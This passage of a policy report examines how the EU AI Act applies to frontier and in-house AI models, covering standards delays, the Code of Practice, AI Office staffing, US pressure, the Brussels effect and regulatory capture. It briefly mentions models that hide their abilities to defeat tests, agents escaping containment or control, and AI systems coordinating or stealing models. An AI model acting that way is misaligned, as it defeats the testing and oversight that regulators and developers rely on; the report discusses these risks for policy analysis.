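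The in-house reading is also strongest here. A company that builds its products with an internal model can hardly claim that the model is not essential to providing them, so recital 97's exemption for purely internal processes would probably not apply.

The Act is least likely to cover the last case, a model that the company never sells and that causes no incident. Such a model could still be dangerous, since a system that was automating most of its maker's research would fit this description until something went wrong. If all the training and use took place outside the EU, the in-house reading would not cover it either. Only the broadest version of the life-cycle reading would, and a court might well ask what connected such a model to the European market.

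Applying the rules to these models would still leave problems with enforcement. The Commission's strongest measures are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which would do little about one that is not on the market. The Commission could still ask for safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify what they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. He also warned that a company can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. Outsiders would find that claim especially hard to check for internal models.

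### What a ruling or an amendment would settle

The Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. If the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic and the company appealed, the Court could decide whether a company's own use of a model counts as placing it on the market, and whether the testing exemption ends when internal use begins.

A ruling might still leave open the hardest question, the status of models that never leave the company. If one of the models involved was already on sale, or went on sale later, the judges could decide the dispute on that basis. There might also be no ruling, because the Commission can settle a case by making remedies offered by the provider binding. That would probably improve security sooner than a lawsuit, but it wouldn't clarify other companies' duties.

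The Commission could meanwhile revise its guidelines to explain how it treats in-house research agents, so that companies would at least know what the AI Office expected of them. But guidelines do not bind the Court, and a company that disagreed would have good grounds to challenge the Commission's interpretation.

The Parliament and the Council could settle more by amending Article 2 to cover general-purpose models that a provider puts into service for its own use, and by limiting the testing exemption to work inside effective containment. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, so covering these models doesn't depend on a broad reading of what counts as placing a model on the market.

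European legislators would also have to decide what connection to the EU brings an internal model under the rules. One option is to cover the internal models of any company that sells general-purpose AI in the EU, wherever it trains and uses them. That would cover OpenAI and Anthropic and remove the incentive to keep a model away from European staff. But companies that sell nothing in Europe would fall outside the rules, and a company with a valuable enough internal model would have another reason to leave the European market.

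## Technical standards and how fast they can be written

Even where the Act clearly covers a model, it gives little technical detail. Article 55, for instance, doesn't specify which tests a provider must run or how much risk is acceptable. In EU product law, this kind of detail usually comes from technical standards. Standards bodies can revise these without an amendment to the law, so standards are one of the main ways the Act could keep up with AI, if someone can write them fast enough.

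### How a standard gets its legal force

The Commission does not write harmonised standards itself. For AI it turned to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* divides the procedure into six steps, and the European Commission explains most of them in its own questions and answers:

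1. The Commission sends a request that specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Experts draft the text. For AI they sit on a joint committee called JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but take no part in the drafting.
3. The draft goes to an enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties comment on it.
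4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union.

The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company following the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

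Writing standards also involves decisions that are not purely technical. The European Ombudsman, looking into a complaint about the process, observed that CEN and CENELEC have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of safety. A standard can therefore matter more in practice than the article of the Act it supports.

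### Standards for processes and standards for results

A process standard specifies how a company should organise its work, such as by putting someone in charge of risk, keeping test records and investigating accidents. A performance standard sets a result that a product must achieve, such as a model refusing 99.9% of the requests for help with nerve agents in a particular test.

Performance standards usually age faster because they depend on a test. Attackers find new ways to phrase their requests, developers train their models on questions similar to the test's, and a score of 99.9% gradually means less. Limits defined by the harm itself are an exception. For decades, and across several generations of aircraft, aviation regulators have asked that a catastrophic failure be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Aircraft engineers can estimate that probability from the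 failure rates of parts, but nobody can yet estimate the probability that an AI model will escape human control.

Process standards last longer because they specify little about the technology. They are also weaker, since a company can follow every step and still release a dangerous model. An existing process standard may also not suit a new law. The Commission judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, did not match the Act, and asked for a new standard.

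The European Commission described the standards it requested in 2025 as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but the first to arrive, EN 18286, is a process standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management systems of high-risk AI providers, including governance, documentation and control of the product's life cycle. Some of the other drafts come closer to measuring results. The cybersecurity draft, for instance, gives objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal.

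### The early case for standards

In GovAI's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon argued that standards could help countries and companies coordinate on advanced AI. He wrote that standards from non-governmental bodies can influence national policies, international institutions and individual companies. He added that standards can build trust between states and between rival laboratories, keep attention on safety during research and deployment, and let laboratories share information about threats without encouraging a race.

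His argument assumes that companies will adopt the standards. Cihon pointed to cybersecurity, environmental management and quality management, where standards had spread around the world through treaties, national laws, public procurement and market pressure. But he also acknowledged, according to the summary reprinted in Finadium's *FHI*, that market forces are not enough to make companies adopt standards for fundamental research and other work far removed from a sale. A hospital can refuse to buy uncertified software, but customers have no such leverage over a research model that a laboratory uses only in-house. The EU can replace market pressure with legal duties, although it is unclear whether those duties apply to models that never leave the company.

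O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung applied the idea to transformative AI in 2022. They observed that standards are often an important part of safety regulation, and suspected that existing standards bodies would not adequately address transformative AI by default. If so, policymakers would overlook good safety practices unless someone had identified, refined and legitimised them in time. They therefore urged people working on AI safety to start investing soon in influencing standards.

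This is a reason to prepare standards early, but it gives no reason to expect the usual bodies to do so. The EU's experience supports both points. As Soder and Prović note, the Code of Practice resembles the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and builds on commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Practices developed outside government reached the regulator in time, but through the Code rather than a standards body.

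A reader commenting on *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* objected that a safe developer would have to go beyond any standard, so following its clauses would only be a distraction. Standards might also slow down responsible companies and let a reckless one win the race. This second worry is weaker in the EU than elsewhere, because a company that ignores a standard must still meet the legal duties behind it. The first is more serious, because a company gets a presumption of conformity for meeting the standard and no further credit for doing more.

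The kind of standard also matters. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found broad agreement that standards were important for the safety of frontier AI, but people were often unclear about what "standards" meant or which type was needed. Existing international standards work had concentrated on market efficiency and ethical concerns.

### Why the high-risk standards were late

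The Commission sent its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish by August 2025. In April 2025 they told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. They wanted the standards to reflect the state of the art and have the agreement of European stakeholders, which takes time.

That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including a small group to finish six delayed drafts, aiming to deliver by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the formal vote. JTC 21 then publishes the standard and immediately starts on the next edition, where it deals with the comments from the enquiry. This saves time, but companies may have to work with a standard before JTC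 21 has addressed criticisms of it.

EN 18286 came out in July 2026. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was almost 41 months after the first request.

Most of the others are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft closest in subject to Article 55, went to enquiry only in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, reached enquiry the same month, more than eight months after its due date, and its publication is planned for January 2027. The logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, reached enquiry 15 months late, and its publication is planned for May 2027. Even without further delays, the cybersecurity and logging standards will miss the end-of-2026 target.

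The delay in the standards led the EU to change the law. The Digital Omnibus moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. A recital in the text on EUR-Lex gives the late standards as a reason, along with missing guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. Industry had also lobbied for a postponement, but the problem with the standards was real, since companies would have had no cited standard to follow on the original date in August 2026.

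The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). If the logging standard appears in May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three months left before the duties apply. The legislators also gave the standards bodies more work by telling the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and older product laws together. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU has only gained time. Her main complaint is that the Act demands too much, but people who want stronger rules could make the same criticism of the delay.

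### The drafting calendar and the models

While JTC 21 was working, AI companies went through several generations of models. The table compares the two, using METR's time horizons:

| Date | Standards for the AI Act | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards | GPT-4, released in March, has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes |
| August 2025 | The original deadline passes | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with a time horizon of just over 3.5 hours |
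| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go to enquiry | Claude Opus 4.6 has reached about 12 hours, and an early Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 |
| October 2026 | The first standard takes legal effect | OpenAI has begun to release GPT-6 Astra |

In the time it took to produce one standard with legal force, the time horizon of the best models grew more than 270-fold.

This comparison is a little unfair to JTC 21, whose standards are not about frontier models. A recruitment program needs to keep logs regardless of which new models OpenAI releases, so most of these standards will probably still be useful when they arrive. A second round might also be quicker, because the committee was writing its first standards for a new law and began before legislators had agreed on the text. But the table suggests what would happen if the same procedure had to produce rules for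 frontier models.

### No standards yet for general-purpose models

The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements "without undue delay". It must also request standards for the duties of general-purpose model providers "as applicable", which gives it more freedom over whether and when to ask.

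By December 2026 no such standard existed, and there was no sign that the Commission had requested one. The ten subjects in its request to CEN and CENELEC all concern high-risk systems. JTC 21 had 18 publications and 35 more in development as of July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité. The data sheet's list of the main ones includes nothing on general-purpose models.

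Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission was deliberately delaying work on standards so that it could test the Code of Practice first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first standard would take effect around June 2030. In those 41 months, models' time horizons would grow about 80-fold at the average rate METR has found since 2019, and about 1,200-fold if they doubled every four months. Neither trend is certain to last that long, but even at the slower rate, models would be far more capable when the standard took effect than when drafting began.

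International bodies may produce standards sooner. The same Luxembourg data sheet lists projects of the international AI standards committee on risks in generative AI, AI testing, and the data that incident reports should contain. European bodies can adopt international standards in full. The adopted standards would still need to be cited in the Official Journal to give a presumption of conformity, and the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that citation is not automatic.

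### The Code as a bridge

For now, the Code of Practice serves in place of technical standards. Soder and Prović describe it as a response to the slowness of the standards bodies, which could not have finished their procedure before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which took 11 months and drew contributions from about a thousand participants. The legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly for lack of standards, but they kept the dates for general-purpose models. The Code is probably the best evidence so far that the EU can produce technical rules for AI quickly.

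The Code was written quickly, but it has less legal force than a standard. The Commission and the member states' board have assessed it as an adequate way to show compliance, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof does not shift to the Commission as it would with a harmonised standard. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which could have given the code general validity across the EU. Instead, the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. This should make a revised Code easier to put into use, but it will have no more legal force than the present one.

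More than twenty companies have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Uuk. Meta declined, but it still has to meet all its duties under the Act and may face closer scrutiny. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. That chapter covers the most dangerous capabilities, so xAI's partial signature leaves less of a gap there than Meta's refusal does.

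The Code is supposed to be easy to update, but when it was published the EU had not worked out how to update it. Soder and Prović listed this among the AI Office's unfinished tasks. The AI Office now chairs a taskforce of signatories, and the amended Article 56 requires the Commission and the board to regularly evaluate whether the Code is achieving its objectives. Neither arrangement sets a deadline for revising the Code.

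The Code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a new version can refuse to sign it, as Meta refused to sign the first. This gives the AI Office a reason to avoid changes that would drive signatories away. The Office could still enforce the Act against a company that refused, but it would have to rely on the broad wording of Article 55, which the Code was meant to make precise.

If a revision of the Code took 11 months, as the original did, time horizons would grow three- to seven-fold in the meantime, depending on which of the two rates holds. A narrow change should be much quicker. After the episode on the German wiki, for example, the drafters could add coordination between agents on outside websites to the list of reportable incidents without changing the rest of the Code.

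### Detail that expires and judgement left to companies

Soder and Prović describe a familiar dilemma for regulators of fast-changing technology. Rules that are too specific are obsolete before they apply, while rules that are too vague leave companies unsure what compliance requires. Vague rules also let companies decide what is safe enough, which is a problem when the danger is severe. The Code has detailed procedures but still leaves that decision to companies.

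The Act relies mainly on the phrase "state of the art" to keep its testing requirements current. A duty to use state-of-the-art tests becomes stricter as tests improve, without any amendment. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests and one of the better reasons to expect Article 55 to last. But it works only if the field has good tests, and a model that hides its abilities may defeat all of them. For high-risk systems, the Commission's request refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which takes time to establish. A few frontier companies may also know the state of the art better than anyone else, which would make it hard for an official to tell them that they have fallen behind it.

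The phrase also loses some of its effect once a harmonised standard exists. The Commission cites a particular edition, such as EN 18286:2026, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply until the Commission changes or withdraws the citation. An outdated standard can therefore do more harm than outdated guidance, because it protects companies that follow it. If the EU had cited a standard in 2023 for testing general-purpose models, a provider in 2026 could have run those tests on a model that acts unaided for hours, and the AI Office would have had to prove that this was not enough. The Commission's decision to wait leaves companies without certainty but avoids creating this protection too early.

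Scheduled reviews are a partial remedy because they keep a standard from being forgotten, and JTC 21's plan to begin the next edition immediately is sensible. But a review on a fixed date may come long after the change that made it necessary, and the new edition must still go through drafting, enquiry and citation. It would be better if specific events triggered a review, such as a model reaching the maximum score on the recommended tests or an incident that fits no reporting category. The Commission would still need to withdraw the old edition's citation quickly, without waiting for the replacement.

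Another option is to standardise how companies measure a capability and set the limit in a document that officials can change faster. JTC 21 is already drafting a standard of this kind for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. For general-purpose models, a standard could specify how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, how many attempts the model gets, how to check whether it has detected that it is being tested, and how to report uncertainty. Companies' results would then be comparable, which they often are not when each company designs its own evaluation. The AI Office could use the same method on several models and notice when one company's estimates were consistently too low.

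Test methods also go out of date, as METR's tasks did when models reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. But general rules for a good test should last longer than any particular set of questions. A standards body can handle these rules, along with formats for incident reports and basic security for stored models, because they change slowly. The tests themselves, and the results that should stop a release, need a document that can change within months, currently the Code.

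Even when a risk can be measured consistently, someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable. A test method can show that a model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, but banning the release of such models is a separate decision. The AI Office could propose a revised Code with common limits for the four compulsory risks, replacing the limits that providers now set themselves. Providers would then have to decide whether to sign the revised Code.

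## Whether the AI Office has the staff, independence and leverage

Somebody has to judge whether a company has kept to the limits on risk, whichever document contains them. Supporters of the Act want the AI Office to gain experience on today's models so that it is ready for stronger ones. That plan depends on how much of what the Office builds now will stay useful, and on whether the Office can make a large American company act against its wishes.

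### What carries over from one generation of models to the next

The legal powers carry over most easily to transformative systems, because the Commission's right to demand documents, test a model or fine a provider does not depend on how the model works. These powers also seem to have changed how companies behave. In March 2026, before the powers took effect, an AI Office official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). By early November, every company had answered the safety questions the Commission sent in August, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

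The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses to report suspicions about the provider of a model they build on, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The whistleblower channel could become more valuable as models improve, because a company's staff may be the only people who know what an internal system can do.

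Only some of the arrangements for secure access to models will carry over to stronger agents. Officials can reuse agreements on who may log in and how to protect a company's secrets. But testing an agent also requires an environment it cannot leave, and in 2026 two of the leading companies failed to provide one. Each time the AI Office tests a stronger agent, it will need better containment or will have to trust the provider's.

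Working relationships between regulators and AI companies continue when a company releases a new model, though they depend on particular people and a fine might end them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission early about their summer incidents, but it had no power to punish them at the time.

Evaluation methods and technical knowledge need the most rebuilding. Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that advanced models are getting harder to assess, and that assessing them takes a high level of expertise and enough time (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). A specialist who learned to test chatbots in 2024 has since had to learn to test agents that work for hours. The Office therefore has to keep hiring and retraining people, which has been one of its weaknesses.

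### Counting the staff

Published figures for the Office's size differ widely, mostly because they count different groups:

| People | What the figure counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | The whole AI Office | June 2026 |
| More than 125 | The whole AI Office, on an older count | About September 2025 |
| 71 | The two units that enforce the Act: regulation and compliance, and AI safety | July 2026 |
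| More than 40 | The AI safety unit | June 2026 |
| 36 | The unit that evaluates models | July 2026 |
| 60 | The scientific panel, which advises the Office | June 2026 |

The two June staff figures come from Virkkunen's answer to a member of the Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figure of 71 is from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the 36 from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). It is unclear why Stan's number is slightly lower than Virkkunen's for what appears to be the same unit. About half of the Office does not enforce the Act and works instead on matters such as robotics and innovation.

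The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission promised. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June (Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024)). In early 2025 it had about 85, about 30 of them assigned to the Act, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review. The Office passed 140 staff roughly two years late.

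Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two enforcement units during 2027. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion of 38 people, which is probably the same recruitment drive. If so, most of the new team had not started work when enforcement began.

Filling all the posts would bring the two units to about 111 people. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted 200 in the two units.

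Testing every major model would roughly take up the time of all but a few of the unit's 36 people. If the Office assigned three testers to each of the Code's four compulsory risks for the 20 working days that the Code considers appropriate for most tests, each model would take 240 working days of staff time. If ten companies each released three models a year, the total would be 7,200 days, or about 33 people working full time. That would leave about three people to read the companies' reports and investigate incidents.

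The Act does not require the Office to repeat every test, and checking a few models closely might be enough to keep providers honest. The Office can also hire outside experts. But it needs enough specialists of its own to choose the right models to check and to notice when a contractor's work is poor.

### The scientific panel

The panel gives the Office expertise it could not easily hire. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission. Thirteen of the 60 come from outside the EU, whereas the Office's own staff must be EU citizens. In October the panel and Virkkunen discussed the summer's incidents and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In November the panel began planning work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, the European Commission reports.

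Panel members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, so the panel cannot replace permanent staff who follow one company for years. The panel's rules on EUR-Lex call for members to publish declarations of interest. In July, the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as its lead scientific adviser, and in November the Commission still listed him as a panel member. If he still sits on the panel, one of its independent experts also works for the Office, which the panel advises.

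### Pay, recruitment and the British comparison

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from about September 2025, found that the Office was advertising jobs at salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are good by academic standards, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs in that time. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, about 19 months before the Commission announced Abate's appointment.

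The Office has still attracted some strong specialists, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and Simon Möller from Google. People who could work for a regulator with real powers care about more than money.

The UK's AI Security Institute has grown faster than the AI Office. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles, and it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, judging by their LinkedIn profiles.

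The totals of 250 and 140 are hard to compare, because the institute does research and the Office also writes guidance, runs legal cases and promotes innovation. A fairer comparison is between the institute's 90 technical staff and the Office's safety unit of about 40, most of whom have technical backgrounds. The institute has more people who can test a model, but no British law requires companies to cooperate with it. The Office has legal powers but fewer testers, which should be easier to fix. A government can hire testers within a year or two if it pays enough, while the Office's powers took more than five years to arrive.

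### The first requests for information

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal article on Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August instead, but Borak had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of the 29th (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)), which may explain the later date.

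Reports also differ on how many companies received each kind of request. A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Mondaq article and Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) both apply that number to the copyright requests alone. Virkkunen put the numbers at about 10 companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her rounded figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so "more than 30" probably covers both kinds of request.

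In its safety requests, the Commission asked how companies protect their models and buildings, including against theft by another AI system. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what companies do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said the Commission had enclosed guidance on how an external evaluation should work. Some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

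The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks on compliance. Starting with these companies was sensible because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, and because it gives companies a reason to join the talks.

Mätzler notes that the Office called each document a "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's procedure for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, according to the Mondaq article, ignoring a request can also lead to a fine.

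The Office thus used its powers in August, within about three weeks, which is quick for a public body. But checking a company's answers about its security takes more skill than asking the questions. Eleven weeks later, officials were still analysing the replies, and by early December there was no public sign that the Office had tested a model under Article 92.

### What the Omnibus added

Besides delaying the high-risk rules, the Digital Omnibus gave the Office more power over finished products. The Office is now solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act covers. It therefore supervises both OpenAI's model and any agent that OpenAI builds on that model and sells in the EU. This makes it somewhat easier to decide where a model ends and a system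 begins.

For these systems, the Office can question people and inspect a company's premises. The new powers, which a second article on Mondaq compares to those of a competition regulator, include periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe about €2.7 million a day, so after about seven months the penalties would exceed the maximum one-off fine for a model provider.

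The inspection power has two limits that matter for advanced AI. First, it covers only systems within the Office's responsibility, so to inspect a company over an unreleased model, the Commission would first have to show that the company had built the model into such a system. Second, European inspectors would need American consent to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, though they can visit an office in Dublin.

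The Omnibus also gave the Office more work. Since 2 December 2026, it has shared responsibility with national authorities for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Such cases have identifiable victims who need help at once. A small office could reasonably give these cases priority, leaving less time for a risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

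### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy and is not independent. It enforces the rules, but the Commission also expects it to promote AI for its economic benefits. Virkkunen has the same two roles. In the TVN24 interview in which she described the safety requests, she called faster development of European models "the most important thing", so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. In a press release, the Commission also urges more investment in the EU's own "sovereign" advanced AI (European Commission).

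The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, until Congress split it up in 1974 because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The AI Office could face the same conflict if a European company such as Mistral built a model with serious risks. Its dual role also means that American companies can present any strict measure as industrial policy, even if the safety case for it is good.

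A separate agency would reduce both suspicions, but it might be weaker. The Commission has experienced enforcement lawyers and can withstand a long fight with a rich company. It also enforces competition law, and in the week before the AI Act's enforcement powers began, the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, according to McNeil. Being part of the Commission therefore does not stop the AI Office from acting, but the people who decide on a fine also have to think about trade negotiations and European start-ups. Industry can also influence the Office, which raises the separate problem of regulatory capture.

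### Pressure from Washington

McNeil reports that the EU's large fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Such tariffs would hit European carmakers and wine producers, who have nothing to do with AI, and their governments would probably ask the Commission to back down. Limits on chip exports would hurt Europe's plans for its own AI models.

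Europe also depends on American suppliers for much of its software, and frontier cyber capabilities come mainly from outside the EU, according to a July 2026 document from the Council of the EU. Anthropic voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency use of Mythos before the Commission could demand access. A regulator may hesitate to punish a company whose tools its colleagues need.

In Lisbon, however, Virkkunen pointed out that several US states were also investigating AI companies, ECO reported. Those investigations make it harder to call European enforcement an attack on American business. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Brussels hoped for a global agreement on AI after the US midterm elections, while civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Officials who want American help with an agreement have a reason to be careful about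 when they open a case. If pressure influences them, outsiders may see only a delay or a mild settlement, and either could have an innocent explanation.

### The Brussels effect

The Commission's strongest sanction is to exclude a model from the EU market. Its influence on companies elsewhere rests on the "Brussels effect", a term the law professor Anu Bradford coined in 2012. A company will follow EU rules everywhere if the EU market is too valuable to leave and a separate European product costs too much. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide.

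Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the EU's rules. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the AI Act, and that the de facto effect was especially likely for high-risk systems from large American companies. Anderljung is now on the scientific panel.

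Whether a company applies EU rules worldwide, known as the de facto effect, depends on which of three options costs it least. Suppose a company makes €2 billion a year in the EU. Following the rules worldwide would cost it €300 million a year. Following them only in Europe would cost €100 million, plus €400 million to maintain a separate version. Leaving the EU market would cost the full €2 billion. The company would therefore follow the rules worldwide, since that costs least.

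In some ways, general-purpose models suit this argument better than the products Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind. A company trains one expensive model for the whole world, so it can hardly protect only the European copy from theft. A duty to test the model before release also benefits users everywhere. But filters on answers and limits on who may use a tool are easy to vary by country, so a company could apply the stricter ones only in Europe.

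The effect fails if the company prefers to leave. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next image-capable Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint concerned privacy law, but the episode shows that a large company can do without a European release. Transformative AI could make complying far more expensive. Suppose EU rules would delay an internal system that does most of a company's research, and the company valued the lost time at €10 billion. It would lose much less by giving up the €2 billion in European profits from the example above.

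Europeans may face danger from a model even if its developer stays out of the EU market. Someone in another country could use the model to attack a European hospital or design a pathogen, and an escaped agent could reach a European server from anywhere. Exclusion from the market works best against a company that wants European customers and whose model mainly endangers those customers.

Exclusion also becomes harder to use as models become more useful. If European companies relied on one model for much of their research, a ban would immediately put them behind their competitors, and the provider would know it. The Commission could more credibly threaten to restrict only the riskiest functions, but it would need staff who understood the model well enough to identify them.

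For models that stay outside Europe, the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules, matters more. If the United States or China did so, their own authorities could inspect laboratories that the AI Office cannot enter. The EU cannot make either country pass such a law, but it could offer them its reporting forms, test methods and enforcement experience.

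## Regulatory capture

Even a well-staffed regulator can be captured, meaning that it serves the companies it supervises rather than the public. The companies that the AI Office supervises help to write its rules and supply most of what it knows about their models, so critics fear that they will steer the rules towards their own interests. This risk is particularly serious for the argument that the EU's rules can scale, because that argument relies on officials being free to revise the rules, and officials can use the same freedom to weaken them.

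### What counts as capture

The modern idea of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry generally acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He attributed this to producers being easier to organise than customers. A rule that raises prices may cost each customer only a few euros a year, too little to fight over, but be worth millions to each of a handful of producers. Producers can also reward politicians with campaign money or later jobs (ProMarket, 2021).

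Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. His general claim was also too strong, since governments have imposed many rules, such as bans on tobacco advertising, over the regulated industry's objections.

Carpenter and Moss (2013) proposed a stricter definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry's own intent and action repeatedly direct regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's. This can happen in the text of a law or in the way officials apply it. Their definition can serve as a test with three parts:

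1. There is a public interest that someone can state.
2. Policy has moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wants.
3. The industry acted to bring this about, and its action caused the move.

Suppose several companies ask the AI Office to extend the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach from five days to 15. If the Office refuses, their lobbying has failed. If it agrees because they show that five days is too short to find the cause, it has relied on their expertise. If its staff had already reached that conclusion, the two sides agree. If it gives in to pressure despite good evidence that the delay would endanger people, and makes such concessions repeatedly, it has been captured. The last three cases look much the same to an outsider, who sees only that the industry asked for a change and got it.

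The public interest can be hard to define. Democracy Journal (2015) discusses the worry that claims of capture are often just accusations of bad faith that distract from a policy's merits. It answers that people in a democracy always disagree about the public interest and have to argue it out. The AI Act makes this a little easier by listing its aims, which include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. But it also aims to promote the use of AI, so a concession to industry does not necessarily conflict with the law's aims.

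Capture is also a matter of degree, as Moss and Carpenter stress. A company might capture one clause of the Code of Practice while the rest still serves the public well.

### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. Two interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with people in EU civil society, and one with a British expert. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

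They showed the interviewees a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI:

| Route | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
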